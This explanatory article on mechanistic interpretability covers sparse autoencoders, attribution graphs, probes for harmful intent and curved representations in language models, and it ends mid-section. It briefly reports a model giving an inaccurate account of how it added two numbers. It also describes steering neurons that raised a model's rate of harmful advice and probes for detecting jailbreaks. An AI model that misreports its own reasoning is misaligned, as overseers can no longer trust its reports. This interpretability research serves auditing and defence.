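# Which Model Behaviours Resist Being Broken Down into Concepts People Can Name

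## What is it to break a behaviour down into nameable concepts?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary is to come next. Developers write a training procedure that adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good, but they don't write the methods the finished model uses to add two numbers or refuse a request. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such methods by examining the model's internal activity. Researchers usually split that activity into parts, name each part in ordinary language, such as "Texas" or "harmful request", and try to show how the named parts produce a behaviour, meaning a regular pattern in the model's outputs over some set of inputs.

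The strategy has worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others. For anyone who hopes to check models by looking inside them, it matters whether the poor cases include dangerous behaviours, especially deception.

### Activations, directions and superposition

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers for each token, typically thousands of them, called an activation. Attention layers move information from one token to another. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of simple units called neurons, process the information at each token separately. Both read from the residual stream, a running vector at each token, and add their results to it, as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes. Later layers get their input from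 this stream, so it is a natural place to look for what the model has computed so far.

A single neuron usually seems to respond to several kinds of thing at once, according to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), so researchers look for directions instead of trying to match each neuron to one concept. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in an activation, and it can be present more or less strongly. The classic illustration comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for single words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if one direction carried gender and another royalty.

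Representing concepts as directions also lets a model hold more concepts than an activation has numbers. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but vastly more at nearly right angles. Packing extra concepts into an activation this way is called superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated it in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training tiny networks to compress five made-up features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but packed in more when each feature was usually absent.

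Superposition causes interference between features. Five directions spaced evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. These false readings do little harm if features seldom occur together, and a network can filter out small values. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. Later tools rely on the assumption that at least superposition occurs in real networks.

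### Sparse autoencoders

If a model's concepts overlap in this way, nobody can find them by reading the numbers one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a feature: a direction that researchers take to stand for one concept. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the result as

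$$x = \sum_{i} f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $x$ is the activation, $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature on this token, which is zero for nearly all features at any one time. The bias $b$ is a constant offset, the same for every input. The error term $\epsilon(x)$ is the unexplained remainder, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The dictionary in this case had 64 times as many entries as the activation had numbers.

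The 2024 paper *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* gives a made-up example. In the sentence "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might split the activation on "me" into "personal pronoun", "indirect object" and "playing sports" features, each with some strength.

Training penalises the size of the error and the total strength of the active features, so the SAE has to reconstruct its input accurately from few active features. Neither penalty depends on what a feature means. A person or another language model proposes a label afterwards by looking at the texts on which the feature is strongest. The equation holds for any dictionary, however bad, because $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever is left over. The size of this remainder matters (1–15% of the variance in the small model that Marks and colleagues studied), as does whether the model uses it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A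 Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that anyone who uses an SAE has already accepted the theory that features are rarely active and lie along straight lines.

### Probes, ablation and steering

An SAE finds parts in a network, and people then have to work out what they are. To build a probe, researchers instead choose a concept in advance, such as whether a statement is true, collect activations from examples with and without that property, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart.

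Ayonrinde and Jaburi set three conditions for saying that an activation represents a property. The activation must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it harms performance on the relevant task. It must also be possible to make the model mistake its input for one that has the property, by inserting the information where it does not belong. A successful probe shows only that the first condition is met, because the model might carry the information and never use it.

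To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene on its activity. Ablation removes part of that activity by setting it to zero or to its average value, and researchers then check how the output changes. With an SAE, they typically set one feature's strength to zero and leave the error term unchanged, as in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Steering adds or removes a direction while the model is running to push its behaviour one way or the other.

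In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of intervention to groups of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Without intervention, their prompt about leftover pills drew harmful advice from the model in 28% of runs. Silencing 13 neurons that respond to the word "pills" raised the rate to 88%, but also made about a fifth of the answers incoherent. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous", which the user in the prompt directs at the assistant, raised the rate to 90%.

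### From Dallas to Austin

In the best-known complete example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated which it does in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

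They began by building a stand-in for the model, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*. The stand-in replaces the MLPs with a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder, here with 30 million features. A transcoder takes the residual stream as input and predicts what the MLPs will add to it, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation from that same activation. The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference. They also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. The stand-in then gives exactly the same outputs as the original model on that one prompt.

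Next comes the attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the errors and the candidate outputs. An arrow from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

which is the strength of $s$ times the connection between the two. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input, so one can trace any feature back to whatever drove it. Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows. An algorithm prunes the graph, typically cutting the nodes tenfold at a cost of about 20% of the behaviour explained, and people then read the features that remain and group those with related meanings.

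For the Dallas prompt, the six groups were "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the two-step route, the "Dallas" features drove the "Texas" features, which, together with the "say a capital" group, drove "say Austin".

This finding comes from the stand-in, which could reach the same output by different means, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they pushed the Dallas features below zero, the Texas features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

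The result has held up in a different model with different units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), an earlier paper by the *ADAG* group, traced the same prompt through the raw neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Of 257 important neurons, 23 were picked out by hand, and these fell into the same six groups as in the Claude study. Arora and colleagues later automated the whole procedure, including the labelling. Silencing the group that their system labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

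"Austin" was still the model's top answer. Pushing Texas features hard in the negative direction changes the answer, while removing this group only weakens it. Either some of the Texas information was outside the group, or the model also reached "Austin" by another route. There is reason to suspect the second, because Lindsey and colleagues found direct connections from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step path in Claude. The Dallas example is also a selected success. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

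### Completeness, faithfulness and nameability

The Dallas case looks convincing because it goes a long way towards meeting three separate demands. An explanation should cover the behaviour (completeness), the model should really work the way the explanation describes (faithfulness), and a person should be able to name the parts (nameability). Each can fail while the other two hold:

- Completeness: the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is real and every step has a name, but it leaves out the direct path.
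- Faithfulness: asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1, a method that has a name and gives the right sum every time, and that the model does not use.
- Nameability: a full list of the weights and every multiplication covers everything and is exactly how the model works, and nobody can read a concept off it.

In the addition case, the attribution graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the answer, and the other looked up the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. An observer who saw only questions and answers could not have told whether the model did this or carried the 1. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. Only explanatory faithfulness meets the demand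 above.

Terms vary across the literature, which causes some confusion. Marks and colleagues use "faithfulness" for a measure of coverage, which they compute by setting everything outside a proposed set of parts to its average value and finding what share of the model's performance remains. On grammar tasks, such as choosing "is" or "are" to fit the subject, fewer than 100 nodes, some of them error terms, were enough to preserve most of the performance, while preserving half of it took about 1,500 neurons. But the 86-node circuit that they annotated by hand for one such task, which they had kept small so that people could label it, scored only 0.21. Completeness and nameability often conflict in this way, because every part that improves coverage is one more part to understand.

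Whether a concept is nameable also depends on who is naming it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that which explanation is best depends on the concepts its reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it. Someone who wants a rough explanation for steering a model can accept gaps that someone certifying a model as safe cannot.

### How a behaviour can resist

An explanation can fall short because of the method or because of the behaviour being explained, and it can be hard to tell which. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half the poems they examined, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for the rhyme word before it began the second line of a rhyming couplet. In the other half, they could not tell whether the transcoder had failed to learn a feature for the planned word or the model had not planned one.

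The simplest possibility is that the tool is inadequate. The concept may be in the model and have an ordinary name, but only a better dictionary would include it, or the method may ignore a whole class of mechanism. When the same researchers traced how the model gets from "small" to its opposite, "large", one crucial interaction seemed to work by changing the attention patterns, which a graph that holds those patterns fixed cannot show.

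A second possibility is that a model records a quantity as a position along a curve that spans several dimensions, so no single direction represents it. An SAE, which represents features as single directions, may split the curve into pieces that are each hard to interpret without the rest.

A behaviour may also be produced by many parts that each contribute a little, or over many steps, some of which involve the model writing text and later reading it back. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare systems of several interacting models to a flock of birds, where studying each bird may not explain how the flock behaves. In the extreme case, a system would act on knowledge or a goal that no part of it records.

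Finally, a part may be confined to one place and contribute to the behaviour, yet have no name. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It used a Fourier transform, a decomposition into waves, which researchers recognised only in retrospect. Mathematics already had a name for that technique. When no name exists, methods that interpret a model through words are at a particular disadvantage. Anthropic's Jacobian lens, for instance, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, and it can list only words from the model's vocabulary.

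## How much stays unexplained, and is the method to blame?

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts. This estimate of how much current methods explain depends on the researchers' own judgement of what counts as satisfying, and a graph can be unsatisfying for many reasons. People who train SAEs usually report variance explained and loss recovered instead, but an SAE can do well on both while missing most of what a model represents.

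### Variance explained and loss recovered

Variance explained compares the error of the reconstruction with how much the activations vary to begin with:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is an activation, $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and one that always outputs the average scores 0. Because the score averages over many tokens, a feature that is active on one token in a hundred thousand hardly affects it, even if the model's output on that token depends entirely on that feature.

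Loss recovered measures the damage to the model's predictions. A language model's loss is, roughly, its average surprise at the token that actually comes next, so lower is better. Researchers measure the loss with the model running normally, with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, and with the activation set to zero. They then work out how much of the damage from zeroing the SAE avoids:

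$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}}$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the SAE and 10.0 with the activation zeroed. The SAE recovers 7.6 of the 8.0 points, or 95%. That score can overstate how completely the SAE accounts for the layer, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost anything would score well by comparison. Against milder damage that raised the loss to only 4.0, the same SAE would score 80%. The remaining gap of 0.4 may also be as large as the gap between a good model and a far smaller one, because each further reduction in loss takes much more compute than the last.

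In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. It scored 98.2% against the zeroing baseline, but with the reconstruction spliced in, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues think the compute figure is the more natural one to report.

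Neither score measures whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a separate feature for each. Such an SAE would be a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from its features.

### What the remainder contains

Larger SAEs leave less unexplained, but the remainder apparently doesn't shrink to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve relating the error on GPT-4 to the compute they used for the SAE, and the fit improved substantially when they allowed the curve to level off above zero, which it did at about 9% of the variance. They had not been sure that there should be a floor, and suggested that activations may contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, plain noise. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family need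 larger SAEs to reach the same error.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the remainder. They took published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and collected about 247,000 activations. They tried to predict each SAE's error from the activation with a linear map, which computes only fixed weighted sums of the activation's numbers. They fitted the map on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest.

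The map predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in the vector's size, which would not be possible if the errors were random noise. Across individual SAEs, the figures ranged from 15% to 72% for the vector and from 70% to 95% for its size.

Features missing from the dictionary would produce this pattern. Suppose a dictionary lacks two features, each either absent or present at strength 1, whose directions are at right angles to each other and to everything else. The error is then the sum of whichever of the two are present in the activation, and a linear map can compute it from that activation. The squared length of the error is the number of these two features present (0, 1 or 2), so a linear map can predict that too.

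Engels and colleagues also found that larger SAEs mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a small SAE's error on each token by a single constant predicts a larger SAE's error well. The linearly predictable part of the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, although their extrapolation suggests that some of it would remain even in a very large SAE. The rest, which they call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size in the middle layers of both Gemma models when the number of active features per token was fixed. It fell somewhat in the other layers they checked.

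Does the nonlinear part of the error come from the model or from the SAE? Engels and colleagues trained one new SAE on the linear part of an SAE's error and another on the nonlinear part. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer ordinary features that a larger dictionary could capture, but the differences are small. Gradient pursuit, a slower and more accurate way of choosing which features to activate, cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. So a poor choice among the available features is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear error.

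The available features could still be the wrong ones. An SAE is a nonlinear function of the activation, so any mistakes it introduces would tend to end up in the nonlinear part, along with any structure in the model that SAEs cannot express. I don't think these experiments separate the mistakes from that structure.

The nonlinear part of the error does affect the model. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the reconstruction, the loss improved roughly in proportion to that part's size.

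### Removing the remainder from a circuit

The unexplained remainder affects specific behaviours as well as average loss. When Marks and colleagues removed error terms from their grammar circuits, removing those of the residual stream did far more damage than removing those of the MLPs and attention layers.

The damage doesn't prove that the error terms carry concepts, because deleting one also produces an activation unlike those that later layers normally receive, which could break the behaviour by itself. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE reconstructions hurt a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size. But follow-up work by Stefan Heimersheim with Jake Mendel and with Daniel Lee found that the difference disappeared when the random change pointed along the difference between two real activations. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic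 Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), notes that an experiment which edits a feature and drops the error term measures the effects of both changes at once. Keeping the error term isolates the effect of the edit.

The size of the remainder also depends on the input. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on typo-free children's stories, then trained SAEs on its activations for the same stories. When every word contained a typo, the SAE at layer 6 used nearly 30% more features on average, and they report that unfamiliar inputs often raise the reconstruction error too. They interpret the extra features as spurious concepts in the model. But the SAE wasn't trained on activations from misspelt text either, so it may have produced some of the extra features itself. Under either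 explanation, a score measured on ordinary text probably overstates how well an SAE covers the unusual inputs an auditor would want to try.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the true features of GPT-4 or Gemma, so when an SAE lacks a feature, it is hard to know whether the SAE missed it or the model never had it. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing SAEs on artificial activations made from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and added up about 20 at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and the correct number of active features.

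In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The SAEs found almost only the most common features.

Although fitting 3,200 directions into 100 dimensions is demanding, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. BatchTopK, a close relative, explained about 67% of the variance in the same data but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK activates a fixed number of features on every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. This small design difference determined whether the SAE found nearly all the features or almost none, so the method was clearly at fault here.

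Real language might be easier to explain. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small language model whose neurons are readable. The five-layer model was trained on short children's stories and allows only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active on any token. GPT-4o mini described what the neurons respond to, and its descriptions predicted whether a neuron would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. On 14 of 15 test prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the model's probability for the next word, and the median was 12 neurons.

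Each MLP's output in this model is a sum of eight known vectors, which exactly fits the assumption behind SAEs. An SAE with 8,192 features, eight of them active at a time, explained about 96% of the variance in the middle layer's output. Yet the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the nearest SAE feature was only 0.465, where 1 means they point the same way. A transcoder for the same layer reached 0.709, and it still did better than the SAE when the researchers varied how many features were active and how those were chosen. Attribution graphs use transcoders, so this result is mildly encouraging for them, although 0.709 is still well below 1.

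The same paper shows how unreadable neurons can be mixtures of readable ones. The researchers trained an ordinary MLP with an eighth as many neurons to imitate the sparse one. Each neuron in the smaller MLP drew most of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons, and one mixed body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Someone who saw only the smaller MLP might have concluded that the layer had no nameable concepts.

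Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a transformer's weights sparse instead of its activity, and also obtained small circuits that people can inspect. Models like these are useful for grading interpretability methods, but the sparse transformer mostly learned surface patterns, characters' states and simple story conventions, so it can't show how well an SAE or a transcoder would do on abstract reasoning.

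### Faults in the dictionary

In full-sized models, researchers have to look for signs that a dictionary reflects the SAE's training more than the model. Two well-known faults are feature splitting, where the dictionary spreads one concept over several narrower features, and absorption, where a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. Suppose a dictionary has features for "animal" and "dog". Both should activate on the word "dog", but the SAE is trained to use fewer features, and it can do so by building the animal direction into the "dog" feature. The "animal" feature then activates on cats and horses but not on dogs, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive feature as a sign that the information is absent.

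Dictionaries also vary with the random seed that sets the starting point of training. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features, which should not happen if an SAE just uncovers a model's own parts. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across runs. For instance, two SAEs may find the same plane but represent it with different pairs of axes. The plane would then be a property of the model, but its division into single features would come from the SAE.

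More training data makes the features more repeatable. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared their features with those of an SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared only if it closely matched a counterpart in both the direction it detects and the direction it writes. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference at 5 million, so stopping on the basis of that score alone would have been far too early. Looser matches can be quite wrong. One paired a feature for medical topics with a feature for mathematical expressions and code.

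Readable features are also weaker evidence than they look. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which SAEs got similar interpretability scores in several settings whether they were trained on transformers with random weights or on trained transformers. A random transformer has learned nothing, so the readable patterns must come from elsewhere, presumably the text.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tried the reverse, a real model with a partly random SAE. They kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

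The comparison is less damning than it first appears, because these features had plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 to some other direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. SAEs with completely fixed random directions did worse than trained ones. They explained 58% of the variance in one comparison where a trained SAE explained 85%, and scored 0.57–0.62 on editing where a trained one scored 0.72–0.74. Even so, when random directions do this well on a benchmark, a good score on it doesn't show that a dictionary has found the model's concepts.

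A sensible label can also hide what a feature does. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both respond to green things and promote words for green. When the model was asked for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feeds into features for the numerical colour codes used in web pages, and suppressing it changed the model's answer about the code for green.

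Labels may not carry over between prompts either. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, gave models the same requests with irrelevant context added, in different formats, or with small edits. In all 27 SAEs they tested, across eight models, adding context or changing the format shifted the active features more than small edits did. An explanation based on one version of a request may therefore fail on another.

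### SAEs against simpler methods

These faults would matter less if SAEs worked well in practice. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and tested the detectors on others. They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous prompt.

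An ordinary linear probe generalised better than SAE features. The researchers had expected the reverse, because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. On the new data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.999, meaning it almost always scored a harmful request above a harmless one. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between single features and the probe.

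Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. The probe's score fell very little on familiar data but by 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data, so some of the information about harmful intent was in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

The team could not tell whether the SAE had failed to learn the concept or the model had no basic concept of harmful intent, in which case the probe would be combining many other concepts. Either way, the activations contain a direction that tracks harmful intent, and the SAE did not isolate it. The team cut back its basic research on SAEs because of this and similar work.

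*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with simpler ones on many datasets. SAE probes sometimes beat the simpler ones on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of baseline methods did not consistently improve results. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels called these results "substantially more negative" than their earlier ones and suggested that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

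The pattern is similar for steering. Smith and colleagues cite a negative result from Wu and colleagues, whose benchmark AxBench compares SAEs with simpler ways of controlling a model. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues reports a later test of making Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. A simple method subtracts the average activation for other text from the average for text in that language. It scored 84.5 when applied to the raw activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions acted on different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

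### Detection and discovery

These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because an SAE learns its dictionary without labelled examples of the target. Defenders of SAEs reply that their value is in discovery, when an investigator doesn't yet know what to look for. Smith and colleagues found an example in their own project, where one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the probes they reported, so the winning probe's success was partly due to the SAE.

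Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also expose such accidental patterns, for example by showing which ordinary texts a probe responds to most strongly. This still requires a labelled dataset. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend a probe when the target is known, and consider an SAE more compelling when investigators can reuse its dictionary across many questions.

 

SAEs can help auditors discover a behaviour only if their dictionaries cover the relevant features, and in the tests with artificial data they found mostly common features. Dictionaries are therefore most likely to have gaps for behaviours that a model shows only rarely, which are the ones an auditor most needs to discover.

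### Telling a tool failure from a property of the model

An investigator can test whether the method is to blame for an unexplained behaviour by changing the tool while keeping the model and behaviour fixed. If a larger dictionary, more training data, a transcoder or a labelled probe finds the missing concept in the same activations, the first tool was at fault. Harmful intent in Gemma is an example, at least in the sense that the activations contained a usable direction for it.

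If the unexplained part stays the same size across tools and seeds, and interventions show that it still affects the behaviour, the cause is more likely to be a property of the model than a flaw in the tools. The tools should also have passed a test on a model with known parts, because several tools can miss the same thing. Repeated failures make this explanation more likely but don't prove it, because a later tool could still succeed, which would prove that the earlier ones were at fault.

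By this rule, the nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers may be a property of the model, because it persisted with larger dictionaries and a better method of choosing features. But both changes kept the assumption that each concept has a single direction.

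## Which computations use shapes instead of single directions?

A single direction suits a concept that is present to varying degrees, but some quantities are better represented by other shapes. A circle can keep the seven days of the week in order and also place Sunday next to Monday, which a straight line cannot do. Researchers call such a shape a manifold, meaning a curve or surface in activation space along which some quantity varies. A circle takes up two dimensions, but one number, the angle, gives a point's position on it.

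### Days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circles for days of the week and months in the older models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features that point in similar directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and examined the resulting clouds of points.

A two-dimensional cloud of points might still be two ordinary features. Engels and colleagues call a cloud reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes makes its two coordinates statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names. A cloud is also reducible if it is a mixture of features that never occur together, such as separate directions for breeds of dog. To test for independence, they look for the rotation at which one coordinate gives the least information about the other. To test for a mixture,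 they look for the thin straight band that contains the most points.

A circle of radius 1 fails both tests. If the horizontal coordinate is 0.6, the vertical one must be 0.8 or −0.8, and rotating the axes does not remove this dependence. No thin band contains most of the points either. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a score that combines the two tests.

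The models also use these circles. On questions such as "Two days from Monday is", Engels and colleagues moved the point on the circle to another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

A model can store months on one shape and calculate with another, so someone who finds only the first shape can get the calculation wrong. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14. In one layer, 28 neurons do much of the adding, and silencing them cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. These neurons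 also use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of the 12 used for months.

The weekday circle may not be a continuous ring. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation around the circle in equal steps at an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Engels and colleagues had seen phrases like "very early on Monday" shift the activation towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between days stand for times of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction outside the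 circle changed it by one to two hours.

A list of seven named states might describe the weekdays quite well. But weekdays are discrete, so a quantity with many more values is a better test of whether models compute with curves.

### Counting characters in a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of fixed width. To predict the next token in such text, a model has to detect when a line is full, but the tokens it receives come without character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published by Anthropic in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of their prompts, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should break the line.

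The model first has to count. The researchers averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which form a twisting curve. They argue that a curve is a good compromise between a straight line and a separate dimension for each count. On a straight line, either neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart or the activation for 150 would have to be enormous, while separate dimensions would take up far too much room. A linear probe still predicted the count almost perfectly ($R^2$ of 0.985), so a successful linear probe doesn't prove that the model represents a quantity along a straight line.

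The model then compares the count with the line width, which it stores on a second curve at the newline tokens. An attention head transforms the activations of the current token and an earlier one, and takes more from the earlier token when the results line up better. Before this transformation, the two curves are poorly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Certain heads rotate them so that each count lines up almost exactly with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the last newline when the line is nearly full, whatever the width. One head alone gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left, but the outputs of several heads with different offsets add up to a distinct position for each number.

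Finally, the model has to check whether the next word fits. It represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary identified where lines should break with an AUROC of 0.91.

The interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline, and inserting the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. Gurnee and colleagues also found that some counting heads attend to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. When they put "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the line's length, the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 other character pairs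 they tried disrupted the prediction much less. This error seems hard to predict from the model's outputs alone.

The researchers found these curves using a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. Ten of the features cover the count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three are active at a time, and together they rebuild the curve closely, with slight kinks. But the dictionary breaks one curve into ten pieces, so a rotation of the curve becomes a complicated set of connections between pieces. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden on the reader a "complexity tax".

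T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports curves similar to Claude's in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, and a much weaker one in GPT-2, which is also bad at the task. Automatically written feature labels often left out the connection with position. Methods that rely on words do no better, because character counts are absent from J-space, the part of a model's activity that the Jacobian lens describes.

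### Why a dictionary splits a circle

Suppose a model stores the time of day as an angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1, so that

$$x = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta)$$

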